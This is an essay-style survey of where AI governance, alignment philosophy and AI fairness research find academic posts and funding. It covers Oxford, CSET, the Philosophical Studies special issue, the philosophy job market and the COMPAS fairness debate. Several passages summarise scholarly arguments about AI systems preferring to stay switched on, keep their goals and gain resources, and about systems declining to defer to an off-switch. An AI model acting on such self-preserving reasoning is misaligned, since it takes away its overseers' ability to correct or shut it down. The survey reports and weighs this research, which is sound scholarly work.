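AI governance returned to Oxford under a different host, the Oxford Martin School, which houses the AI Governance Initiative. The school grew out of the James Martin gift that also paid for FHI's first researchers. Robert Trager, one of the initiative's directors, had led a team at GovAI. The other director, according to the school's *Agentic inequality* page, is Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning whose chair should survive if the initiative closes.

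The researchers have less job security. The Oxford Martin School's *Vacancies* page advertised two posts on verifying rules for AI data centers, with a deadline of 9 November 2026. Both last two years, and one pays £40,178 to £48,700. The Oxford Martin School's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Law* is a one-year post, and the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics* (2026) is also fixed-term. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a technical governance program at Oxford, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). That is about £1.06 million a year, enough for a good-sized team, but the funding is temporary.

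The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 as part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, with most of its early money coming from Open Philanthropy. Its February 2021 report *AI Verification* considers how to check that states obey rules on military AI, such as a ban on certain autonomous weapons. CSET's staff write mainly for policymakers, so publishing a report quickly matters more to them than getting it into a journal. For a young researcher who wants to become a professor, this experience may count for less than a few good articles.

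Carnegie Mellon has perhaps the best arrangement for someone who works between fields. Justin Canfil, a political scientist, is an assistant professor at its Institute for Strategy & Technology. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026), published in *International Organization*, develops a theory of when new technologies disrupt international law. The subject is legal, but the article met the standards of a political science journal, and Canfil's institute needs teachers.

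Law schools can offer tenure to someone interested in AI governance, though usually for teaching another subject. A school hires a professor to teach administrative law or contracts, and the professor then writes about AI treaties. The permanent post remains in the subject taught, so its next holder may have no interest in AI. Public policy schools also tend to hire economists and political scientists for general courses. People with mixed training can find suitable positions outside universities. LawAI's *Dr Matthijs Maas* page, for example, describes a researcher with a doctorate in law and a master's degree in international relations, who is also an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

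### Does governance need its own discipline?

AI governance may not need its own department. Governments that want a treaty need people who can draft it, negotiate it and predict how rivals will respond. Each of these skills takes years to learn, and a graduate of a mixed program might be only moderately good at all of them. Jacobs's comparison with AIDS research fits governance better than agent foundations, because a lawyer can draft an inspection clause once an engineer has explained what the inspectors will measure. Schools of international affairs already hire almost entirely from other fields, so a specialist in AI treaties would fit in there.

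Oxford seems to share this assumption. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* invited social scientists at different career stages to a program that requires no prior knowledge of AI. Participants learn enough about AI to study it with the methods they already have, and can stay in their own fields.

Nuclear arms control is an encouraging precedent. According to an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, the one category that would have required intrusive inspections. Over the following decades seismologists, without leaving their field, became much better at telling distant explosions from earthquakes. Their work helped make possible the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force.

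Seismologists had to determine whether a tremor came from a bomb and, if so, how large the bomb was. Nobody can yet give engineers a question that clear about AI. A limit on computing operations is a stopgap, and a better rule depends on which abilities are dangerous, whether anyone can measure them, and whether a rival would allow the measurement. An engineer, a lawyer and a political scientist who work separately can each easily wait for the others to settle the rule. The division between fields therefore does most of its harm while people are still choosing a rule.

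A few secure posts for people who can work on the rule itself would probably help more than a new department. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where physicists have worked on nuclear policy since the 1970s, is one model. Oxford's two verification posts combine the right kinds of work, covering both technical and political ways of checking compliance, but anyone who starts one in early 2027 will need another job by early 2029.

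## Philosophy departments and journals as a partial home for alignment

Some alignment questions are already questions in ethics, and a philosophy department can give an ethicist a permanent job, whereas Oxford's verification posts last two years. Philosophers also accept a good argument as finished research, so a department can support this work without a laboratory or a large grant.

### Which questions fit

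Ethicists and political philosophers study whose values should guide a powerful system when people disagree. Epistemologists can ask when to trust a system's reports about itself. Philosophers of mind can ask whether it has beliefs or goals at all, and decision theorists already work on whether it would let people switch it off. A department can hire for this work without creating a new specialty, by advertising for an ethicist and choosing one who writes about AI.

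D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the areas of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most. Anyone with a good argument can contribute to two of these, giving systems ethical principles and making them accept correction. Two others, interpretability (trying to understand a model's internal workings) and scalable oversight (trying to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), usually require experiments before philosophers have much to argue about.

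Philosophy referees are poorly equipped to judge alignment experiments. Suppose a paper claims that a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, reveals what the model believes. A philosopher of mind can judge whether the probe has found anything that deserves the name "belief". Few could check the code, say whether a result from one small model would hold for a larger one, or estimate what it would cost a company to run the probe on every conversation. A philosophy hiring committee would similarly struggle to assess a candidate whose best work is software.

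Philosophers sometimes publish experiments. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein, whose decision theory appeared in the Journal of Philosophy, and Daniel Herrmann tested two existing methods for finding out what a model believes. Some probes that sorted true sentences from false ones did badly once the sentences contained a "not". They then argued that such methods would probably fail even if models do have beliefs, because a probe trained on true and false sentences may pick up something that merely goes along with truth, such as how often people repeat a sentence. Unlike the experimental results, this argument also applies to later models, which is probably why the paper suited a philosophy journal.

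### A special issue on AI safety

That paper appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal of analytic philosophy. The issue's listing in Digitale Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library's catalog, has 22 papers totaling 584 pages. The issue grew out of a 2023 fellowship for philosophers run by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows wrote 18 papers. Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, edited the issue. At least seven of the lead authors are mentioned in the fellowship's news.

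Rutgers hired Kirk-Giannini in 2019, but not for this work. His interests included the philosophy of language, the philosophy of religion, and decision theory. He had begun to work partly on AI and ethics as a graduate student, and he held the fellowship in 2023.

The editor of a special issue has already decided that its subject is in scope. The issue is therefore good evidence that papers on AI safety can satisfy a leading journal's referees, but weaker evidence that an editor handling regular submissions would have sent them to referees.

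In the issue's opening paper, *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include every effort to prevent harm from AI. They object that reserving the name for work on catastrophes caused by future systems marginalizes research on bias, misinformation and privacy for no good reason. The rest of the issue still concentrates on the narrower set of risks. More than half of the papers concern loss of control, human extinction or the assumptions behind those fears, three are about switching systems off, and only one has "bias" in its title.

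Publication was slow by the standards of AI research. William D'Alessandro released a draft of his paper in May 2023, the journal accepted it in May 2024 and put it online that June, and the full issue is dated July 2025.

### Arguments about catastrophe

Many fears about advanced AI rest on instrumental convergence, a claim from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a system will probably want to stay switched on, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any ultimate goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the claim by asking what an agent would do if its desires were random.

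If an agent ranks outcomes A, B and C at random, its favorite is equally likely to be any of the three. Given one button that leads straight to A and another that lets it choose later between B and C, it will press the second two times in three. An agent with random desires is therefore more likely to keep its options open. Gallow also found a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards leaving less to chance, but no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. His result assumes that desires are drawn at random, but companies train their systems towards particular goals, which could make the biases stronger or weaker.

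David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence. Thorstad points out that good ideas tend to get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that computing runs into physical limits. Suppose each improvement makes a system 10% faster at research, but the next improvement takes 20% more work. Each improvement then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.09 times as long as the last, and progress slows. If the next improvement takes only 5% more work, each one takes about 0.95 times as long as the last, and progress speeds up.

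Thorstad thinks that the best-known philosophical defenses of the hypothesis, by Bostrom and David Chalmers, don't provide enough evidence for the second pattern. His paper began at the Global Priorities Institute. In a later research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute said it was just as interested in careful arguments against AI catastrophe as in arguments for it. Philosophers have made the question more precise but can't settle it, because it now depends on how much AI systems speed up AI research, and the companies that build those systems have the best data on that.

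Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) conclude in *AI safety* that some safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. Under those assumptions, safety work is like giving better equipment to a climber who is certain to fall, because the climber then falls from higher up. They consider several replies, including optimism about avoiding failure, and find difficulties with each.

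The argument depends almost entirely on failure being certain. If safety work made a failure ten times as harmful but cut its probability from 100% to 5%, the expected harm would fall by half. An engineer would want to know what probability is realistic, and no argument of this kind can establish that.

### Values and moral status

Some papers in the issue are closer to traditional ethics. Deontologists hold that morality consists largely of duties and prohibitions, such as a ban on killing innocent people. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that a machine that obeyed such rules would not necessarily be safe. When a respectable moral theory conflicts with safety, he thinks designers should choose safety. For example, some philosophers have argued that people should not have children, because causing harm is wrong and every life contains suffering.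 It would be dangerous for a very powerful system to act on that conclusion.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* belongs to political philosophy. They reject two popular answers to what alignment should aim at, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects many people who want different things, or explains why those people should accept what the system does. They propose that systems follow principles that result from a fair process. A critic could reply that people also disagree about which processes are fair, but that is an old problem in political philosophy, so the referees knew how to assess it.

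Robert Long and two co-authors consider the moral status of the systems themselves. If an AI system could suffer, some safety measures would look troubling, because researchers deceive models in tests, monitor them constantly, alter them and shut them down. Long and his co-authors conclude that the tension between AI safety and AI welfare is moderately strong. Their conclusion matters for the hypothetical candidate too, since she shows models false shutdown notices in her experiments. Whether models have welfare is a question for philosophers of mind, and ethicists can work out what would follow if they did.

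### Did the journals improve the work?

The best evidence that philosophical standards sharpened the arguments is how philosophers refined earlier claims. Bostrom listed goals that nearly any system would share, and Gallow showed which ones follow from a particular set of assumptions. Computer scientists showed in the off-switch game that an uncertain system would defer to its operator. Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, published in the special issue, then identified two gaps. A system might not value learning what its operator wants, and even if it did, it might not expect to learn this by deferring. On some theories of how to handle risk, an agent can sensibly refuse free information, a point more familiar to decision theorists than to machine-learning referees.

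But these papers each settle a small point. Journals in analytic philosophy favor a single claim that other philosophers can attack, and authors who need tenure have good reason to supply one. The paper by Levinstein and Soares left out AI altogether. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, addressed the whole problem in a series of LessWrong essays called "How do we solve the alignment problem?" The ninth essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is about the sense in which alignment is a philosophical problem as well as a scientific one. Such a series would be hard to split into journal articles without losing its purpose, which is to fit the parts together.

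The fellows of the Center for AI Safety posted drafts on LessWrong as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* to get comments, and sent papers to journals for credit. This works for individual points, but nobody in a philosophy department gets much credit for working out what the 22 papers together imply about how to build a system.

The journal *Philosophy of AI*, founded for the subject, has since tried a broader format. In *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”*, Löhr (2025) writes that he and Vincent Müller wanted to provide "a clear disciplinary home" for the field, something Sandberg thought the Future of Humanity Institute lacked. The journal is free for readers and authors. Its first volume opens with a long paper by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, followed by four responses and a reply.

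The opening paper splits the argument for extinction into the claims that AI will become extremely powerful and that it would then destroy us. Humanity could survive if technical obstacles stop AI from becoming that powerful, people ban it, powerful systems have harmless goals, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each of these four safeguards has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. But the safeguards may share weaknesses. For instance, fierce competition between countries could both prevent a ban and weaken oversight.

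Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) objects that the paper never shows that powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. The reply claims only a substantial chance that alignment will fail, not near certainty. Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes the method of starting from humanity's destruction and asking what could prevent it. In an exchange like this, each critic makes a single point while readers can still follow the whole argument.

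### Philosophy posts that mention AI

Philosophy departments have been advertising for people who work on AI. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched the ads on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in English, for AI and related terms such as machine learning and robotics. The share of ads mentioning them rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. For the first part of 2026 it was above 20%, according to Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026). Lassiter puts the uncertainty in any one year at 10–15%, so the 2025 figure could be from about 14% to 18%.

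Meyvis (2026) notes in *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers* that the share of philosophy job ads mentioning AI rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer philosophy jobs in total, not because there were more jobs in AI. For example, if 48 of 400 ads mention AI in one year and 48 of 300 do two years later, the share rises from 12% to 16% while the number of AI ads stays the same. Still, AI ads have held up while other ads have declined, which matters to someone choosing a specialty.

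Many of the posts are secure. Lassiter found that 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term jobs outnumbered tenure-track jobs in the AI ads. This is much better than in AI governance, where the specialized jobs are mostly temporary. Secure jobs could also start the loop that Abbott described, in which professors hired for a subject train students who need jobs in it. A reader of Lassiter's article on Daily Nous predicted, with regret, that even a short boom would shape philosophy in this way for a long time.

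Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, expects many weak appointments because few philosophers have real expertise in AI. Meyvis replies that hardly anyone has long experience with recent AI systems, so philosophers are no worse placed than others. Candidates may also shape their work to fit job ads more than the subject. Another reader advised applicants to publish just enough on AI to claim it as a specialty, then return to their own interests once hired.

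### Catastrophic risk or AI ethics?

Lassiter's count cannot show how many departments want someone who studies catastrophic risk. The specialties he lists for the AI ads include ethics, philosophy of mind, logic and philosophy of computation. An ad for an expert on biased hiring software counts the same as one for an expert on loss of control. One PhilJobs ad for a postdoctoral fellow asked for "Philosophy of AI or a neighbouring area", such as mind or language. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, thinks much of the hiring is philosophy catching up as AI becomes an applied field like bioethics. A student reported hearing that one British department wanted to hire because its undergraduates were asking for a course on philosophy and AI.

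Departments therefore seem to hire for AI in general. Someone who works on catastrophic risk can apply, but a typical ad doesn't favor them over a philosopher of language who studies chatbots.

Money specifically for large-scale risks comes mostly from donors. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg 2026) describes a $5.3 million gift from the foundation Good Ventures to the philosophy department at the London School of Economics (LSE) for a Global Priorities Research Group, which will mainly study the largest challenges from transformative AI. Its leaders, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which closed in 2025. The University of Toronto's philosophy department has started an Artificial Consciousness Initiative with a large grant from Longview Philanthropy, and its agenda includes the safety risks of capable systems. Both initiatives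 were hiring postdocs in October 2026. At $110,000 per person per year, the LSE gift would pay ten people for almost five years.

Some philosophers reject the focus on distant catastrophes. In January 2026 the journal *Philosophy* published a lecture by Alice Crary that the Royal Institute of Philosophy listed as "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI". Longtermists hold that protecting the far future is a moral priority. A specialist in extinction risk may well face someone with Crary's view on a hiring committee.

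Demand for philosophers of AI does not protect philosophy departments. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Wichita State to Eliminate Philosophy Major* that the university will end its philosophy program in July 2027, although current majors can finish. Without majors taking required courses, the university would have less reason to keep a permanent post for a philosopher of AI.

### Philosophers at AI companies

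AI companies can give philosophers the access to models that departments lack. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) names Amanda Askell, Carlsmith, Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and five philosophers at Google DeepMind, including Gabriel. Four of the 22 lead authors in the *Philosophical Studies* issue are on those lists, and Long now runs Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems. A good publication record in philosophy can lead to a company job, and departments then lose some of the people best able to teach the subject.

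There are few such jobs. Google DeepMind did advertise in April for a "Philosopher", and Chalmers thinks demand for philosophers trained in AI exceeds the supply, according to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. But a reader of the Daily Nous list who was finishing a doctorate in AI ethics found that most company jobs required hands-on programming, which philosophy departments seldom teach. Northeastern University runs a nine-week summer program on AI for graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science. That is long enough to learn how models work but probably too short to qualify someone for an engineering team.

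Critics also accuse company philosophers of "ethics-washing", or making a company look responsible without changing what it does. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports the worry that even philosophers who are free to work as they like ultimately answer to investors. Tenure was designed to protect scholars from this kind of pressure. A tenured professor can publish an argument that a company should stop training a model, while an employee may have to make that argument internally, where outsiders can't tell whether it had any effect.

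Some philosophers try to combine a university post with a job at an AI company. Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to work on alignment and the character of its models, and said he would continue teaching at New York University. Five years earlier, Oxford had refused to let Dafoe combine his post with one at DeepMind.

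## Why fairness and ethics research found homes that catastrophic-risk research did not

A philosopher who studies biased hiring software can apply for the same posts in the philosophy of AI as one who studies loss of control, but the first also has colleagues in computer science, law, sociology and information schools who already work on the subject. Fairness research reached all these fields within a few years, helped by a dispute over software that American courts were using.

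### The fairness trade-off

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a program called COMPAS to score how likely defendants were to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its labels were about equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were roughly true.

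The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how that can happen. Take two groups of 1,000 people, where 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second will reoffend. Suppose that in both groups, 80% of the people the score flags reoffend (its precision), and the score misses 20% of those who reoffend.

In the first group, the score flags 400 of the 500 people who will reoffend and 100 of the 500 who won't, so its false-positive rate is 20%. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 who will reoffend and 40 of the 800 who won't, so its false-positive rate is 5%. Someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though 80% of the people flagged in each group will reoffend.

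If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), then

false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

The first group's false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the second's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If an imperfect score has the same precision and miss rate in both groups, only the first factor can differ, and it does whenever the base rates differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the later version of the paper, states the general result that an imperfect tool with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false-positive and miss rates when the groups' base rates differ.

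A designer who wants to lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5% must therefore either catch fewer reoffenders or accept different precision in the two groups. At that rate, only 25 people may be wrongly flagged. If precision stays at 80%, the score can flag just 125 people and catches 100 of the 500 reoffenders. If it still catches 400, precision in the first group rises to 94%, and a flag becomes much stronger evidence against someone in the first group than against someone in the second.

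This result was easy to build on. The proof takes a few lines, so a referee in almost any quantitative field can check it. ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 people, including whether each had reoffended within two years, so a graduate student could test a new method for free. Researchers in different fields could also work independently. Computer scientists looked for algorithms that made the trade-off less severe, philosophers asked which kind of error is unfair, and sociologists asked whether arrest records measure crime or policing. The off-switch game is also a short result that a referee can check, but in 2016 nobody had records of thousands of real systems choosing whether to accept shutdown.

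### Law, information schools and audits

American lawyers already had a doctrine for the problem, called disparate impact. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a hiring test can be illegal if it excludes Black applicants and is unrelated to the job, whatever the employer intended. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a program accepts 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer may have to justify the program. Chouldechova used the same legal term and pointed out that a score free from predictive bias can still have a disparate impact if courts punish people with high-risk scores more severely.

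A law professor could write about hiring software by extending a doctrine that students already learned in employment law, but a lawyer interested in loss of control of AI had no cases to interpret then.

Sociologists had long studied how institutions sort people into categories, and how technology changes that. Researchers at information schools, which hire mostly from other fields, had too. A specialist in algorithmic bias could join a sociology department or an information school and teach its existing courses.

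Researchers could also audit products that companies were selling, by running them on cases with known answers and comparing their errors across groups. This usually required no access to the code. At the first FAccT conference, in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented an audit of commercial face-analysis programs. The programs misjudged the gender of up to 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 another team showed that software used by American hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were. The software estimated patients' needs by predicting the cost of their care, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients.

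### Who paid for the field?

FAccT grew out of workshops. In 2019, a year after the first conference, it joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. Hiring committees in computer science already knew how to evaluate ACM papers, so authors got credit for their work before the conference had much of a reputation.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon then started a joint grant program. The first call for proposals (NSF, 2019) came from both NSF's computing and social science directorates, so a psychologist and a computer scientist could apply together without having to justify why one field's budget should pay for the other. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) reported that each partner planned to contribute about $10 million over three years and that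 Amazon had no role in selection. The final round offered $600,000 to $1 million per project (NSF, 2021), enough to support two or three doctoral students for three years, and tenure committees value NSF grants. *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (Spice, 2021) reported that three Carnegie Mellon teams won awards in one round. NSF put the 2022 awards at up to $9.5 million and now lists the program as archived.

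Private donors also gave early support. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with centers at MIT and Harvard as its main partners. In 2019 the Ford and Hewlett foundations and the think tank New America launched a network of 21 universities to develop "public interest technology", a field that trains people to use technology for public benefit.

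Some of the money went to teaching. Harvard began sending philosophers into its computer science courses in 2017 to teach ethics modules tied to the course material. The following year, Mozilla and three other funders announced up to $3.5 million for similar teaching elsewhere. A module takes a class or two of an existing course, so departments avoid the arguments over course codes and tuition that come with cross-listing. Modules don't create permanent posts, but they give students and professors a reason to regard ethics as part of computing.

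Fairness research therefore found its homes partly because of funding, not on intellectual merit alone. Funders built the field at about the same time as Open Philanthropy was building catastrophic-risk research, but they had an easier job because they could pay departments to do more of what some of their members already did.

Money alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, more than ten times the whole NSF–Amazon program. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) But much of its money went to nonprofits and individuals, while NSF money goes mostly to universities, through peer review. In 2023, four years after the fairness program, NSF opened an equally large program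 on safe learning systems, partly paid for by Open Philanthropy. The technology researcher Shazeda Ahmed, interviewed in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, mentions a $20 million NSF pool for safety work.

### Did better evidence make the difference?

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, and recorded the methods and evidence in each.

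| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Models' internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers use evidence from deployed systems six times as often as safety researchers do, but fewer than one ethics paper in twenty mentions such evidence in its abstract. Most other ethics papers measure models on datasets, much as safety papers do. Audits and court records seem to have helped start the field more than they have sustained it.

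The timing better supports the evidence explanation. Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, years when powerful language models gave safety researchers something to test. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry itself to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, a celebrated mathematician at MIT. That was decades before the AI safety community existed, and no academic field formed around the subject. But the new models arrived together with a great deal of money and publicity, so the dates cannot separate their effects.

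### Fit and politics

Some ethics research also had trouble getting published. In 2024 the journal First Monday published a special issue on power in the AI industry, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. In the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Burrell recalls that many papers on power were circulating without a publisher. A conference had rejected one of Burrell's own, a critique of fairness as a measure of justice that also discusses when software may acceptably replace people's control over their own lives. Metcalf says that earlier referees had told some authors their papers were too negative about the computing community or generalized too much about people in it.

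The editors had a stake in this account, and a referee who says it overgeneralizes may be right. The contrast is still useful because fairness metrics and critiques of power come from much the same community, have similar politics and funders, and differ mainly in form. Computer scientists accepted the part they could state as a measurement problem, as we would expect if disciplinary fit matters most.

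The data on race are consistent with this. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. The four machine-learning conferences published 30. Ethics papers as a whole are much less concentrated, and about two-thirds appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language.

Silva and Oduro interpret the numbers differently, drawing on Sylvia Wynter, a theorist who argued that Western thought treats the well-off white man as the standard human. In their view, AI safety researchers define catastrophe around that figure's welfare, so harm to Black people counts as "bias" instead. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities in its abstract. These counts are low partly because Silva and Oduro assign most research on bias to ethics, whereas the broad definition in *What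 Is AI Safety?* would count all of it as safety. To address this objection, they also checked vocabulary and found that only three of the 254 race-focused papers describe racial harm in safety terms, even though several concern filters for toxic language that misjudge African American English. The gap is real, but it could come from researchers' training and choice of problems as well as from whose welfare they have in mind.

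National politics may also have helped fairness research, since researchers could appeal to universities' public commitments to racial equality. Those commitments have since become a liability in the United States. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases, and NSF began canceling grants related to diversity. Ethics research still made up 6.0% of papers in 2025, within its usual range of 5% to 7%, which is some evidence that politics was not its main support. But papers published in 2025 mostly reflect earlier grants and hiring, and the conferences are international, so it is too early to rule politics out.

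### A closed community?

Another explanation is that catastrophic-risk researchers kept to themselves. The main study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in the same special issue of First Monday. The research took place at Princeton CITP, a technology policy center. According to the center, Ahmed has a doctorate from Berkeley's School of Information.

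The project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving large grants. Ahmed and colleagues looked at whom the fund supported and at 80,000 Hours, a careers website run by effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. They then examined four activities through which the community forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

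They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. The community's activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, follow career advice from people in the same network, take a job at an AI company and read safety research on the forums in the evenings. Members work across companies, universities and policy organizations, which spreads their ideas well beyond the community. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed says that most recruits came from a few disciplines, chiefly computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and that members quickly build on forum posts that haven't been peer reviewed. Ahmed also describes most of the interviewees as very earnest.

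In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now in Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. The reasons quoted in Transformer include "We don't know how to write ML papers" and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Alex Altair of Dovetail told Transformer that hiring someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover existing methods.

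But the study by Ahmed and colleagues covers only one community and deliberately leaves out AI ethics, so it can't show that safety researchers were more closed than ethics researchers, or that being closed kept them out of academic posts. Academics' dismissal of the field may also have made safety researchers more closed. Krueger says most academics long considered alignment "very fringe", and people regarded as cranks have good reason to build their own forums. Probably the dismissal and the closedness reinforced each other. The money was less of a barrier, since some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy time off from teaching and, as Ahmed told Hendrix, treated them as ordinary grants.

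The study has received few direct replies. A LessWrong post of its abstract and introduction drew three comments, all about the prose and formatting. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation but notes that Ahmed and colleagues set no standards for better research. It proposes some, including mandatory public sharing of research materials, so that outsiders can check and challenge the community's claims.

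*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, describes the field differently. Much of the research it covers deals with practical problems in existing systems, such as robustness. The review excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and acknowledges that this omits a significant part of the field. The two studies mostly describe different people, so both can be right.

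### Do the two fields cite each other?

If safety researchers were unusually insular, we would expect them to mention ethics research less often than ethics researchers mention safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide a rough test in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. They used a language model to read nearly all of the papers in full, record whether each one referred to the other field, and score how seriously it engaged with that field.

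Of the ethics papers, 75% never referred to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. Most references were brief, so 95.4% of all the papers counted as disengaged. Among the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 joined them in a shared problem, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Rejection was more common among ethics papers that referred to safety (5.5%) than among safety papers that referred to ethics (0.9%). A common complaint is that attention to future catastrophes distracts from present harms.

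These figures are evidence against the idea that the safety community is unusually closed, at least in its written work. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because ethics papers from 2018 had much less safety research to cite. A passing reference also doesn't prove that an author read the cited work. The engagement scores are less reliable than the simple counts. On a sample, the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons.

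The two fields overlap most on the question of whose values AI systems should follow. Nearly a third of the 59 bridging papers concern moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 deals with robustness to attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. The overlap is therefore mainly on questions that philosophy departments could already accommodate.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Five steps from co-author to co-author connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

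Other details make the divide look less stark. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was already 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence on a few people is typical of co-authorship networks. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used key terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with another pair of specialties, such as robotics and computer vision, which might be just as separate.

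### Ethics outside universities, safety inside them

Several of the best-known ethics groups work outside universities. Data & Society has been an independent institute in New York since 2014. The AI Now Institute began at New York University in 2017 and later became independent, as GovAI did when it left Oxford. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models ended her job at Google. DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Like FHI, these groups depend on soft money and cannot offer tenure. The AI ethics work that found secure homes was mostly fairness research that suited an existing department.

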